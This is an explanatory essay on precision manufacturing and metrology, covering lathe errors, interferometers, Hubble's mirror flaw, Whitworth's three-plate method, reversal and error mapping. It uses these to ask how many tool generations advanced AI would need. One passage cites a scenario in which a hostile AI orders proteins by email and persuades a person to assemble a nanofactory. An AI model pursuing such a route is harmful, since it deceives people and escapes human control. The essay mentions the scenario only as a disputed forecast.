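# Precision manufacturing and measurement as prerequisites for new scientific instruments

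## Why instruments depend on tools, measurement and materials

Precision manufacturing means making parts whose size and shape differ from the design by only a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in a good workshop, and by a few nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre) in the most demanding work. It goes together with metrology, which JCGM (2012), the joint committee that maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines as the "science of measurement and its application". Every scientific instrument depends on both. Before a telescope or a gravitational-wave detector can observe anything, someone has to shape its parts, check them, and find materials that keep their shape.

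Some forecasts about artificial intelligence assume that a very capable AI would soon have instruments and machines far beyond today's. The time this would take depends partly on how many rounds of tool-building are needed to get from existing tools to the ones required for those instruments and machines.

### What a machine tool does

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a mill, that shapes a part by guiding a tool along a controlled path. On a lathe the workpiece spins while a cutter moves along it; on a mill the cutter spins. Someone filing a rod by hand controls every stroke, but a lathe produces a straight rod because the slide carrying the cutter is straight. *Fundamentals of Errors*, a set of University of Utah lecture notes, explains that machine tools track the positions of their slides rather than tracking the cutting edge directly. Any stray motion of the slides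 causes errors in the part's shape.

A slide meant to move in a straight line can also move in five unwanted ways. It can drift sideways or vertically, and it can pitch, yaw and roll (Slocum, 2000, *Understanding and modeling errors in machines*, MIT lecture). Tilts are especially harmful because the displacement they cause grows with distance. If a slide tilts by 10 microradians (a millimetre in a hundred metres), a tool half a metre away moves 5 micrometres out of place.

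The direction of a positioning error matters as much as its size. On a lathe turning a rod 5 centimetres thick, a cutter set 10 micrometres too close to the rod's axis makes the radius 10 micrometres too small, while one set 10 micrometres too high changes the radius by only about 2 nanometres, which almost nobody would notice. Slocum advises concentrating on the directions in which errors most affect the part.

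### Accuracy, repeatability, resolution and tolerance

Engineers distinguish between accuracy, repeatability, resolution and tolerance, although everyday speech uses "precise" and "accurate" interchangeably. Accuracy is how close a part, motion or measurement comes to the true or intended value. Repeatability is how closely a machine returns to the same result each time, whether or not that result is right. The JCGM requires the repeated measurements to use the same procedure, operators, equipment and place, within a short period. Resolution is the smallest step a machine can make, and it limits how good the repeatability can be. Tolerance is a property of the part's design, and is the largest error the part may have and still work.

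Suppose an operator sets a lathe to cut rods 50 millimetres long, with a tolerance of 5 micrometres either way, and the rods come out at 50.009, 50.010 and 50.011 millimetres. All of them are scrap. But the lathe is repeatable to about a micrometre, so an operator who knows that it always cuts 10 micrometres too long can set it to 49.990 millimetres and get good rods from then on. A second lathe cuts rods that average exactly 50 millimetres but scatter by 10 micrometres in both directions, and no change of setting will remove the scatter. The first lathe is better, provided its resolution is fine enough. If it could move only in steps of 20 micrometres, the operator could not make the 10-micrometre correction.

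In JCGM's terms, the constant 10 micrometres is a systematic error, which stays the same or varies predictably, and the scatter is a random error. A user can correct for a systematic error once it is known, and modern machines do so at every point of their travel. Smith's *Quantifying machine error motions* describes measuring how far the axis misses its target at each position, combining the errors, and having the controller command a slightly different position. Builders make the hardware as accurate as cost allows and correct what remains in software.

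This works only if someone can measure the 10 micrometres, which takes a gauge more precise than the lathe. The error also has to stay constant, and heat tends to prevent that. A metre-long steel rod grows by roughly 35 micrometres when it warms from 20 °C, the usual reference temperature for lengths, to 23 °C. Slocum calculates that a metre-tall cast-iron structure with one end one degree warmer than the other grows by 5.5 micrometres, more than the whole tolerance of the rods above. The temperatures also keep changing, so a correction measured in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Slocum recommends simple remedies: insulating the coolant trough, hanging plastic curtains to block radiant heat, and never turning the lights off.

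### How an interferometer measures distance

The finest common gauge for length is the interferometer, which measures distance by counting wavelengths of light. *Interferometry explained*, by Renishaw, a company that makes interferometers, describes the usual arrangement. A half-reflecting surface splits a laser beam in two. One half travels to a fixed reflector and back, the other to a reflector mounted on the moving object, and the two recombine on a detector. The detector registers bright light when the crests of the two waves coincide and darkness when crests meet troughs. When the moving reflector shifts by half a wavelength, the light's round trip changes by a whole wavelength and the signal goes from light to dark and back. The distance is therefore d = Nλ/2, where N is the number of cycles and λ the wavelength. For the red light of a helium-neon laser, at 633 nanometres, each cycle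 represents 316.5 nanometres, and a movement of one millimetre produces about 3,160 cycles. To measure more finely, the electronics must estimate how far the signal has moved within a cycle. *How Accurately Can Your Interferometer Interpolate Fringes?* (Lawall, 2001) treats this step as unavoidable below that distance, and Renishaw gives 1 nanometre as the resolution it reaches this way. The main difficulty is air, whose temperature, pressure and humidity alter the wavelength. Renishaw puts the uncorrected error at 20 to 30 micrometres per metre, so accurate measurement also requires a good thermometer and barometer.

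### A telescope mirror and what stands behind it

A large telescope needs a mirror of known shape. Its makers need a machine that can polish glass selectively, a test that reveals where the surface is still wrong, and glass that keeps its shape when the temperature changes. The Hubble Space Telescope shows what happens when only one of these fails.

Hubble's main mirror is 2.4 metres across. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) explains that opticians make such mirrors by reflecting light off the surface to find its errors, polishing the places that are too high, and testing again, over many cycles. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, relied on a single device for this testing, a null corrector, which consisted of two small mirrors and a lens. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place because the interferometer used to set its spacing had focused on a cap instead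 of the end of the measuring rod. The polishers followed the device's measurements and made the mirror too flat away from the centre. The resulting error in the reflected light was about 250 nanometres, ten times the tolerance. Two cruder tests had shown that something was wrong, but the people in charge attributed the discrepancy to the limits of those tests.

The error in Hubble's mirror was constant, like that of a lathe that always cuts too long, and it was known once investigators had measured the null corrector. It could therefore be corrected in the same way as the lathe's. NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* recounts that engineers designed optics with the opposite error and astronauts installed them in December 1993. The mirror's glass had caused no trouble, and the error stayed constant because the glass had ultra-low thermal expansion.

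Today's chain is longer. The Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, will have a main mirror 39 metres across, made of 798 hexagonal segments. According to *M1 Mirror*, published by ESO, the European observatory building the telescope, the German firm SCHOTT casts the segments from Zerodur, a glass-ceramic that barely expands with heat. Safran Reosc in France polishes them until no irregularity exceeds about 8 nanometres. A Dutch company makes the supports. A French-German consortium makes the roughly 9,000 sensors that detect when neighbouring segments slip out of line, and another German firm makes the actuators that push them back, with an accuracy of 2 nanometres. The segments need a material like Zerodur because window glass of the same thickness, 5 centimetres, would swell by some 450 nanometres per degree, and a warm patch would distort the surface far more than the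 irregularities left by polishing.

After ordinary polishing, Reosc fires a beam of ions at the glass to reach a typical surface error below 10 nanometres. Gouedard, Leplan and Rinchet report this figure from their analysis of over 100 finished segments. Ion beams need vacuum vessels, which in turn need pumps and seals, each with its own makers and measuring devices.

### Designs that nobody has built yet

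AI can already do some of the designing. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) applied it to gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, the American observatory whose interferometers have arms 4 kilometres long. Their search program, Urania, started from thousands of mostly random optical layouts, improved them in simulation, and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it found 50 layouts more sensitive than Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, even after the researchers had retuned Voyager for each purpose. The best were between two and five times as sensitive in their target frequency range.

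The researchers searched only for layouts built from parts that Voyager's designers consider feasible, such as mirrors that lose at least 5 parts per million of the light. Most of the layouts would fit the existing sites without drastic changes. To work out tolerances, the researchers shifted one property at a time by 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, then readjusted whatever an operator could adjust. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but it did not make up for errors in a few properties, and those parts would need careful manufacture. The layout meant for general use would also need better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Laboratories have demonstrated such coatings, but the coatings are still some way from use on detector mirrors.

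Urania's designs look buildable largely because the search stayed close to what people can build. If the program could assume mirrors ten times better, it might well find superior detectors, but somebody would then have to make the mirrors. Later work takes more account of manufacturing limits. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) trains neural networks to replace slow optical simulations, because finding a layout that tolerates manufacturing errors takes thousands of runs. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to simulated detectors. Both papers are still about design, and any better instrument an AI designed would still have to be made.

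### Waiting for each tool, or skipping most of them

New instruments may take a long time to make because each tool must wait for the one before it. Walsh, in an online forum comment, gives less than a 1 per cent chance that today's tooling could build a futuristic power plant designed by a superintelligent AI. Walsh thinks it much more likely that people would have to build factories to make the tooling for further factories, several layers deep. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, which can make about 65 of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines a year. These machines print the finest computer chips. Even if AI did all the engineering and planning, the essay argues, the physical work of grinding the optics and assembling the machines would take time, at least without humanoid robots.

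The opposing view is that a clever enough designer could skip most of the steps. The essay *Contra EY* quotes and disputes the best-known version, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In his scenario, a hostile AI emails DNA sequences to companies that send back proteins, then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form "a first-stage nanofactory which can build the actual nanomachinery". *Toward deep automation* makes the more modest claim that AI could begin to remove a costly bottleneck, the design of specialised production machines, because computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already produce one-off parts with little labour.

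Neither camp says how many rounds of toolmaking are needed. Walsh uses "layers" figuratively, and Yudkowsky's scenario, though fast, still includes a tool that makes a better tool. Engineering analysis does not settle the question alone either. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that such analysis is better for showing that a plausible path to a technology exists than for predicting when anyone will complete it.

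### What counts as a generation

A copy generation is one round in which tools make more tools of the same ability, as when a lathe makes the parts of an identical lathe. A manufacturing generation is one round in which existing tools make tools that can do something the existing ones could not, as when a lathe makes the parts of a lathe that can cut a truer screw than any before it. Hackaday, in a popular introduction to machine tools, notes that with careful design a machine can make a part more precise than itself.

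People often conflate producing more machines with developing new manufacturing abilities. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI might transform industry, imagines robot factories building "more and better robot factories". Building more factories means copying existing ones, but building better ones may require new abilities. The ASML argument is likewise mainly about how fast a company can build a machine it already knows how to make, with little on how many new kinds of machine a new instrument would require.

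Under this definition, generations can run in parallel, so we count only the longest chain. For example, the makers of Zerodur and the makers of ion-beam machines can work at the same time. Correcting a lathe's 10-micrometre error in software adds no generation, because nobody has made a new tool, although making the gauge that revealed the error may well have been one. A generation has no fixed length and could take an afternoon or a decade.

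The count also depends on where the climb begins. Three starting points will serve here:

- Bare hands: no metal, no straight edge, and no flat surface to copy. (Workers can produce a flat surface from nothing flat by rubbing three plates together in pairs.)
- An ordinary machine shop: a lathe, a mill, a flat reference plate, hand-held gauges, and steel from a supplier.
- All of today's industry: everything that some firm can already make, together with the people who know how.

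The new tools a machine shop needs depend as much on what it is making as on where it starts. Hackaday's rough scale puts steam engines and cars at tolerances below a millimetre, and artificial heart valves and spacecraft at micrometres. The shop could make a small steam engine without a new generation of tools. To make a single segment of the Extremely Large Telescope, it would first need low-expansion glass-ceramic, lasers, vacuum equipment and computers, each of which depends on a long chain of earlier technologies. Today's industry as a whole needs hardly any new ability to make that segment. Reosc had already used ion beams for over 30 years, and it refurbished a plant at Poitiers to raise output towards one segment a day.

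Walsh and Yudkowsky both start from today's industry, but they disagree about how far it is from being able to build the machine they have in mind. Yudkowsky's route is short only if the proteins sold today can assemble into a working factory. It also requires suppliers to fill the order.

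## How a less accurate machine can make a more accurate one

If every part came out slightly worse than the machine that made it, accuracy could only decline from one machine to the next. Don Rogers raised this problem in *Lead screws*, a 2003 online discussion among machinists. A lead screw is the long screw that moves a machine's carriage a known distance as it turns. Rogers asked how, if the best one available is wrong by six thousandths of an inch per foot (500 micrometres per metre), anybody makes one that is wrong by only one thousandth (about 83 micrometres per metre). Another member answered that the machine does not have to be accurate if its user can calibrate it and apply corrections.

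Self-calibration means finding a machine's errors without a more accurate reference, by comparing imperfect things in different arrangements. This avoids the problem that a gauge used for calibration must itself be made accurately. In *Self-Calibration*, Evans, Hocken and Estler (1996) surveyed such methods for measuring the features of parts and tried to identify what they have in common. Most of the techniques need only simple algebra and trigonometry, according to *Reversals and error separation*, the outline of a tutorial that Evans gave for the American Society for Precision Engineering (ASPE).

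### Three plates and a flat surface

Machine shops check much of their work against a flat reference plate, but the maker of the first one has no flat surface to compare it with. *Joseph Whitworth*, on Grace's Guide, reprints the Manchester toolmaker's account of his solution from the 1830s. He spread colour thinly on one metal plate and rubbed a second plate over it. The colour marked the high spots, and he scraped these down until the plates matched. But a shallow dome also fits a shallow bowl, so matching did not prove the plates flat. He therefore added a third plate and worked on all three until each fitted both of the others.

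An 1887 obituary on the same site acknowledges that others had proposed the true plane before Whitworth, and Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* says he followed the London engineer Henry Maudslay, in whose workshop he had worked.

A little algebra shows why three plates are enough. Let a be the height of plate A above true flatness at some spot, with hollows counted as negative, and let b and c be the same for the other two. Plates touch everywhere only if each bump meets an equal hollow, so if all three pairs fit:

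a = −b, b = −c, c = −a

Then a = −b = c = −a. Only zero equals its own negative, so a is zero, and so are b and c.

Suppose plate A has a dome 10 micrometres high, and a worker fits plates B and C to it. Each is now hollow by 10 micrometres, so when the worker puts B and C face to face, the gap in the middle is 20 micrometres. This is twice the error of either plate, which makes it easier to find. From the gap, the worker also knows to take 10 micrometres off the rim of each.

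In practice, nobody scrapes that evenly. Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, part of a nineteenth-century workshop manual, tells the worker to pick the two plates that seem to share an error, correct them by equal amounts, and use the third as "arbiter". The plates then swap roles. Holtzapffel expects several repetitions, with increasing care towards the end, because if one spot is scraped too deep, the rest of the surface must be lowered to match. He advises keeping one finished plate as a standard, since copying a good plate is much less trouble than making three from scratch. Weinhoffer (2017), in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, describes a cruder six-step version without colour or scraper, in which a worker rubs the plates together in changing pairs, often with fine abrasive between them.

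The algebra above assumes that matching points on two plates touch, but plates meet face to face, like the pages of a closing book, so the left side of one touches the right side of the other. This reversal matters for a twisted plate, though not for a symmetrical dome or bowl. Ash demonstrates this with three squares of paper in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*. On each square, the upper left and lower right corners have an H for high, and the other two have an L for low. When any square is folded over onto another, every H lands on an L. Three plates with this saddle shape would therefore fit together in every pairing, though none is flat.

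The remedy is to turn one plate of each pair by 90 degrees and compare again, which brings the high corners together so that the plates touch only there. A more complicated saddle can survive this quarter turn, although Ash looked for one and found none. Its height follows xy(x² − y²), with x and y measured from the centre, and it has four high and four low regions alternating around its rim. Three plates with this shape pass both tests, but an eighth of a turn exposes them. It seems unlikely that all three would acquire the shape by accident, but a careful worker has good reason to try several angles.

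### Reversal

A worker removes the errors in the plates by scraping, but often it is enough to know what the errors are, which may take only two readings. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* (2014) describes a machine with two motions, X and Y, that should be at right angles. The operator lines up one edge of a granite square with the X motion, then moves Y to run an indicator, a gauge for small displacements, along the other edge. If the indicator drifts by 8 micrometres over the length of the edge, the machine or the granite may be out of square, or there may be a speck of grit under the granite.

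The operator now flips the square over, turns the indicator round so that it touches the same edge, and measures again along the same line. The machine's error enters this reading as before, but the square's error enters with the opposite sign. If the drift is now 2 micrometres, then:

machine + square = 8
machine − square = 2

Half the sum of the two readings gives the machine's error, 5 micrometres, and half the difference gives the square's, 3 micrometres. The operator can find both errors even though nothing in the shop is truly square. Bricklayers use the same method when they turn a spirit level end for end.

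The method also works for roundness. A spindle, the rotating shaft that carries the work or the tool, wobbles slightly, and the ball used to test it is slightly out of round. Kurfess (2002), in *Precision Manufacturing*, sets out the solution that Donaldson devised. A probe resting on the ball records, at each angle θ, the sum of the ball's error P and the spindle's error S:

T₁(θ) = P(θ) + S(θ)

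The operator then turns the ball half a revolution on the spindle and moves the probe to the opposite side. The probe touches the same points of the ball as before, but a wobble that used to push the ball towards the probe now carries it away:

T₂(θ) = P(θ) − S(θ)

Half the sum of the two measurements is the shape of the ball, and half their difference is the motion of the spindle. Marsh, Couey and Vallance tried this method and two others on an air-bearing spindle (*Comparison of three spindle error motion separation techniques*). All three reliably detected features smaller than a nanometre in both the ball's shape and the spindle's motion.

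Reversal works only if the spindle wobbles the same way both times. For a spindle with ball or roller bearings, Kurfess advises winding it back a full turn between the readings so that the rolling parts repeat their movements exactly.

A workshop can also use reversal to shape a part. The article on the screw in the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica recommends grinding a machine's guideways with a slightly shorter grinder and constantly reversing it, so that the grinder's errors do not always fall in the same place. The article's principle is that "no workmanship is perfect; the design must make up for its imperfections".

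### Closing the circle

Angles are easier to calibrate than lengths because the angles around a point always add up to 360 degrees. *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure* (Estler, 1998) shows how to use this to calibrate an indexing table, a turntable that stops at fixed positions. If the table has three positions, each step should be 120 degrees. The operator mounts two mirrors on the table with a fixed angle of about 120 degrees between them, which doesn't need to be known exactly. An autocollimator, an optical instrument that measures small tilts of a mirror, gives the difference between each step and the mirror angle.

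Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the errors of the three steps and x the error of the mirror angle, all in arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Suppose the readings are:

a₁ − x = 2
a₂ − x = −3
a₃ − x = −5

That makes three equations with four unknowns. The fourth equation is a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, because the three steps bring the table back to where it started and their errors must cancel. Adding up the readings therefore leaves −3x = −6, so x is 2. The steps are wrong by 4, −1 and −3 arcseconds. In general, for n steps with readings m₁ to mₙ, x is minus the average of the readings, and each step's error is its own reading plus x.

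The autocollimator did not have to be very accurate. Estler points out that it sets the unit in which the errors are measured, so if it reads 1 per cent high, so do they. But 1 per cent of 4 arcseconds is only 0.04 arcseconds, on a step of 432,000 arcseconds. Similarly, a 1 per cent error in the indicator on the granite square would change the result by less than a tenth of a micrometre. A rough gauge can measure small differences well, and that is all the gauge has to do here, which largely answers the question of who made it.

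### Averaging

Some errors scatter at random from one reading to the next, and no rearrangement will cancel them exactly. Taking many readings helps. Independent errors partly cancel when added, so the sum of N of them grows only as the square root of N. Dividing by N to get the average leaves:

error of the average = error of one reading / √N

If single readings scatter by 1 micrometre, the average of 100 is good to about 0.1 micrometre. To reach 0.01 takes 10,000.

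In Estler's two-table version, an operator stacks one twelve-position table on another and compares every step of the first with every step of the second. These 144 readings calibrate both tables and reduce the uncertainty of each step to about 28 per cent of that of a single reading. Almost all of this gain comes from averaging, since each step is compared with twelve others. The calibration would have no solution without closure, but closure improves the figure by less than 5 per cent.

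The errors have to be independent for averaging to reduce them. If the room warms during the afternoon and shifts every reading in the same direction, the average shifts too, and taking more readings will not correct the shift.

Averaging can also be mechanical. *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, from Holtzapffel's manual, describes how Maudslay sometimes geared two guide screws together, joined their nuts with a bar, and used the middle of the bar to drive the cutting tool, which then followed the mean of the two screws. If one screw ran 10 micrometres ahead and the other 6 behind, the tool would be 2 ahead. This reduces the typical error by about 30 per cent if the two screws' errors are independent and similar in size. Maudslay also turned steel screws into taps, made dies from the taps, and used the dies to correct small errors in the screws. After much perseverance, he produced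 an excellent brass screw about seven feet long.

### Correcting a lead screw

Averaging two screws still leaves an error, which a maker can remove by knowing how it varies along the screw. A US patent, *Screw-grinding machine*, describes one way to do this. As the master screw moves through its nut, a cam (a shaped strip or disc that a follower rides on) turns the nut slightly in either direction. The cam's shape matches the master screw's irregularities, so the extra turning cancels them and the grinder can cut a screw more uniform than its master.

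The cam can be crude because the mechanism scales down its movement. Suppose the screw advances 5 millimetres per turn, and the follower turns the nut through an arm 10 centimetres long. A rise of 1 millimetre in the cam then turns the nut by about a hundredth of a radian, which moves the carriage by 8 micrometres. Someone who files the cam to the nearest tenth of a millimetre therefore corrects the screw to within a micrometre, which is finer than they could cut directly with ordinary hand tools.

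*Error Compensator for a Position Transducer* describes using a cam to correct the measurement of a slide's position. The cam rides on the slide and turns the housing of the position sensor, which removes reproducible errors that depend on where the slide is. The cam can't correct errors that change from one pass to the next.

A cam corrects one kind of error along one line, but a full machine has many more. Each straight-line axis has six, which are the five unwanted motions described earlier and an error of scale (moving the wrong distance). Kurfess counts 21 for a machine with three axes, six for each axis and three for the angles between them. Many of these also combine, since the effect of a tilt depends on how far the tool or probe is from the slide. Building a cam for every combination would be impractical, but a computer can store the errors in a table and calculate their joint effect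 at each position.

### The M5Z project

The US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, set out to do this in the early 1970s. According to *Three Dimensional Metrology*, NIST's short history of the project, engineers had already tried correction tables but found them awkward on measuring machines and of little use on machine tools. Builders who wanted accuracy had to make the guideways as close to perfect as possible, which was slow and expensive.

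The bureau's team needed a coordinate measuring machine, which moves a probe around a part and records the positions of points on it. They chose one of the best, the M5Z from Moore Special Tool in Connecticut. A poor machine would have had more room for improvement, but most poor machines also had large random errors, which a map cannot correct. The M5Z's errors were already small and, more importantly, it returned to the same place in X and Y to within about 25 nanometres, a millionth of an inch, though it was somewhat less repeatable in Z.

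No company then sold a measuring machine that a computer could run, so the team built a control system from scratch. The machine's main scale was its lead screw, one of the most accurate in the world, but the machine's repeatability was far better than the screw's accuracy. The team therefore used laser interferometers as the scales and kept the screw only to move the table. Stepper motors provided fine motion in steps of about 13 nanometres. These motors draw current and give off heat even when stationary, so the team held them at 20 °C by running temperature-controlled water through copper tubing.

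The team mapped the errors with more interferometers, straightedges and electronic levels. Nobody knew how much the machine bent as it moved, so they measured its errors on a grid of points 5 centimetres apart, throughout the volume it could reach. Later studies found that most machines move nearly as rigid bodies. On such machines, a tilt measured along one line also holds for parallel lines, so the map needs far fewer measurements. In *Error Compensation of Coordinate Measuring Machines*, Zhang, Veale and colleagues (1985) used the rigid-body approach on a commercial machine and also corrected for some effects of temperature.

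Before error maps, an accurate machine needed both good repeatability and very small errors of motion. Afterwards, the errors of motion could be larger as long as they stayed the same, so accurate machines became cheaper to build. NIST credits much of the rapid improvement in coordinate measuring machines in the 1980s to this change. Industry adopted error mapping within a few years of the first experiments, and virtually all coordinate measuring machines now have an error map.

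### What correction cannot supply

A map can bring a machine's accuracy close to its repeatability, but no further. On the M5Z, that limit was about 25 nanometres at best.

Some engineers deny that this floor is fixed. Kurfess quotes John Loxham's claim about automatic machine tools that "there is nothing random or probabilistic about their behavior". On this view, which engineers call the deterministic theory, an error looks random only because nobody has yet found its cause. For example, play between a screw and its nut can make an axis always stop 3 micrometres short of its target. The axis stops to the left of the target when it comes from the left and to the right when it comes from the right, so a list of its stopping places looks like scatter. Once someone records the direction of approach, the scatter resolves into two constant errors, which the controller can correct. Estler makes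 a similar argument about air turbulence, which makes an autocollimator's readings flicker. In principle, one could measure the density of the air along the beam and calculate the effect, but people average the readings instead because it is cheaper.

Loxham's claim cannot hold at every scale, since atoms jostle and light arrives in separate photons. It seems a good working rule for most machine tools, but each cause of error takes work to find, and removing some causes improves accuracy much more than removing others. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a machine with one such error of 5 micrometres and three of 1 micrometre has a total error of 5.3 micrometres. Removing all three small errors reduces the total to 5.0 micrometres, while halving only the large one reduces it to 3.0.

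A map also omits any error its maker did not think to include. Hocken and Borchardt (1979), in *On Characterizing Measuring Machine Geometry*, measured a plate carrying a pattern of points, turned it 90 degrees, and measured it again. Distances that first lay along the X scale now lay along the Y scale, so the two sets of measurements let them calculate both the difference between the scales and any departure of the axes from a right angle. They tested their program on invented data for a machine whose axes were 4.79 microradians out of square and whose scales differed by 13.70 parts per million, and it recovered 4.81 and 13.69. An older program that assumed equal scales left more than a hundred times as much unexplained error in the same data.

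Turning the plate could not have shown whether both scales were too long. If every length on the machine reads 1 per cent too high in every position, the two sets of measurements still agree. Hocken and Borchardt wrote that the numbers can never contain the true scale, because that is "decided by law rather than nature". Angles can be measured as fractions of a full turn, but length has no built-in unit. This limit also affects how people learn the craft. Moore's *Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970), which NIST still recommends to anyone who wants to build a machine like the M5Z, explains how to reach millionths of an inch and has separate parts on geometry, standards of length, dividing the circle, and roundness. A workshop can establish flatness, equal angles and roundness by comparing its own pieces with one another, but to make a metre that agrees with other people's, it needs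 an outside standard or a way of reproducing one, such as light of a known wavelength.

Finally, a machine has to stay accurate while it works. A machine tool pushes on parts harder than a measuring machine does, and the force bends the tool. Kurfess gives the example of a grinding machine so stiff that it would take 5 million pounds of force to bend it by one inch. An ordinary grinding force of 50 pounds still bends it by a quarter of a micrometre, ten times the repeatability of the M5Z. An error map made while the machine is idling would miss this bending, which also varies as the wheel wears and the cut gets deeper. Temperature changes also make a map less accurate, and according to Kurfess, the temperature of the cutting fluid in many plants varies by more than 30 °F (17 °C) with the time of day and year.

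### How much one generation can gain

These methods show that accuracy need not decline from one machine to the next. The gain in one generation depends mainly on the gap between the old machine's accuracy and its repeatability. For example, a one-metre lead screw might be wrong by 500 micrometres over its length but repeat to within 5 micrometres. With a good enough gauge and a correcting cam, a shop could use it to make a screw nearly a hundred times more accurate in a single generation. Mapping the old machine again would then add almost nothing. The next large gain would require better repeatability, and therefore better bearings, a stiffer frame or steadier temperature, which may require new tools.

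The number of rounds depends heavily on the gain per round. If each round multiplies accuracy by a factor g, improving it by a factor G takes log G / log g rounds. Reducing errors from a millimetre to a nanometre is a millionfold improvement, which takes 20 rounds if accuracy doubles each time, 6 if it improves tenfold, and 3 if it improves a hundredfold. Theory does not determine which of these gains is realistic, and the gain need not stay the same from one round to the next.

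The longest chain can also run through technologies other than machine tools. The M5Z became more accurate when the bureau added lasers and a computer, neither of which came from the craft of making better guideways. A shop starting from bare hands could flatten three plates long before it could build a laser or a computer. Its many rounds of scraping would count as one generation, however long they took, because it would have a flat plate only at the end. Copying further plates from that one would not add a generation.

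## Machine tools from the 1770s to the nanometre

In 1775 an English machine builder worked mainly with a hammer, chisel and file, and measured with calipers and a wooden rule. By 1850 the better English shops had lathes, planing machines and boring machines much like those factories still used when Roe published *English and American Tool Builders* (1916). Roe dates most of the change to the forty years after 1800. Several leading makers trained in one another's workshops, so we can trace fairly closely which tool depended on which and how much accuracy each one added.

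### Wilkinson's boring mill

James Watt greatly improved the steam engine by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. He thought of this in 1765 and worked out the essentials within a day or two, but then spent ten years trying to build the engine at full size. The piston leaked because nobody could bore a round, straight cylinder for it, and Watt stuffed the gap with cork, oiled rags and old hats. One of his cylinders, 18 inches (46 centimetres) across, was three-eighths of an inch (9.5 millimetres) wider in one direction than in another. After seeing the engine, the engineer John Smeaton reported that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make it precisely enough.

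Smeaton had designed a boring machine in 1769. It carried its cutters on a long bar held at only one end, and the rough inside of the casting supported them as they advanced, so a crooked casting produced a crooked bore. In 1774 John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who made cannon, ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. The cutters slid along this bar, so the bore came out about as straight as the bar even if the casting was crooked. In 1776 Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a cylinder 50 inches (1.27 metres) across was accurate everywhere to within the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre. The error had fallen from 2 per cent of the diameter to less than 0.1 per cent.

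Wilkinson's machine consisted of oak beams, an iron bar, gears and cutters. Smeaton had access to all of these, so he probably lacked only the idea of supporting the bar at both ends. Once Wilkinson had the idea, he bored his first cylinder for Watt within about a year.

Watt also had to keep the piston rod moving in a straight line. The obvious guide was a flat slide, but no machine could cut one, so in 1784 he invented a linkage of pivoted rods that keeps the end of the rod on a very nearly straight path. Planing machines that could have cut the slide came thirty years later.

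### Ramsden's dividing engine

A sextant measures the angle between two objects in the sky, and navigators used the angle between the Moon and a star to find their longitude. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so an error of one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) in the angle puts the time off by two minutes and the longitude off by half a degree, or 30 nautical miles at the equator. The marks on the sextant's scale therefore have to be very evenly spaced. Until the 1770s, craftsmen such as John Bird set them out by hand with beam compasses, and their accuracy depended on the craftsman's skill.

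The London instrument maker Jesse Ramsden replaced most of this skill with a machine. His dividing engine of the mid-1770s had a horizontal wheel 45 inches (1.14 metres) across, with 2,160 teeth around its rim. A screw meshed with the teeth, and each full turn moved the wheel by one tooth, or 10 arcminutes. Marks on the screw's head divided the turn into sixty steps of 10 arcseconds, each about 28 micrometres at the rim. The operator clamped a blank sextant scale to the wheel, turned the screw by a set amount, scribed a line, and repeated. A sextant's mirror doubles the movement of its arm, so an error of one step in the scale would become 20 arcseconds in the measured angle, or about 10 nautical miles of longitude.

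The engine's accuracy depended on its wheel and screw. Ramsden had to divide the wheel very carefully only once, and every scale he then made on it inherited that accuracy. The screw, for which he built a special lathe, set his engine apart from earlier ones. The clockmaker Henry Hindley had made a dividing engine around 1739, and the duc de Chaulnes had made two in the 1760s. All of these engines descended from machines that cut clock gears.

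The Board of Longitude, which paid for improvements in navigation, funded Ramsden on condition that he publish the design, take out no patent and teach others to build copies. Edward Troughton soon built one and improved on it. The engines were too small to hold the largest observatory circles, so craftsmen went on dividing those by hand into the nineteenth century.

### How a lathe turns one good screw into many

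Workers using an ordinary lathe in the 1790s held the cutting tool by hand. Henry Maudslay clamped the tool in a slide rest, a carriage that moves along straight guides, and drove the carriage with a lead screw geared to the spinning workpiece. The tool advanced a fixed distance with each turn of the workpiece, so it cut a regular spiral.

Let p be the pitch of the lead screw, which is the distance it moves the carriage in one turn. If a gear with A teeth on the work's spindle drives a gear with B teeth on the lead screw, then:

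pitch of the new screw = p × A / B

Maudslay's lathe of about 1797 needed a different lead screw for each pitch. His lathe of about 1800, now in London's Science Museum, had a single lead screw of 30 threads to the inch and 28 interchangeable gears with 15 to 50 teeth. A 15-tooth gear driving a 50-tooth one gives a pitch of 1/30 × 15/50, or one hundredth of an inch, which matches the finest sample screw displayed on the machine.

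The gears change the pitch but do not remove errors. If the lead screw pushes the carriage 10 micrometres too far at some point, the new screw is 10 micrometres out at the corresponding point. The lathe alone therefore makes copies slightly worse than the original, and a maker who wants better ones needs other methods, such as the averaging and correcting described in the previous section. A long nut also helps, because it rides on many threads and averages out their local errors. One of Maudslay's best screws was five feet (1.5 metres) long, with 50 threads to the inch and a nut that gripped 600 of them. If the errors of 600 threads were independent and the nut averaged them perfectly, it would reduce them about 24-fold, though no real nut bears equally on every thread. Instrument makers used this screw to divide scales for astronomy so finely that the marks were visible only under a microscope.

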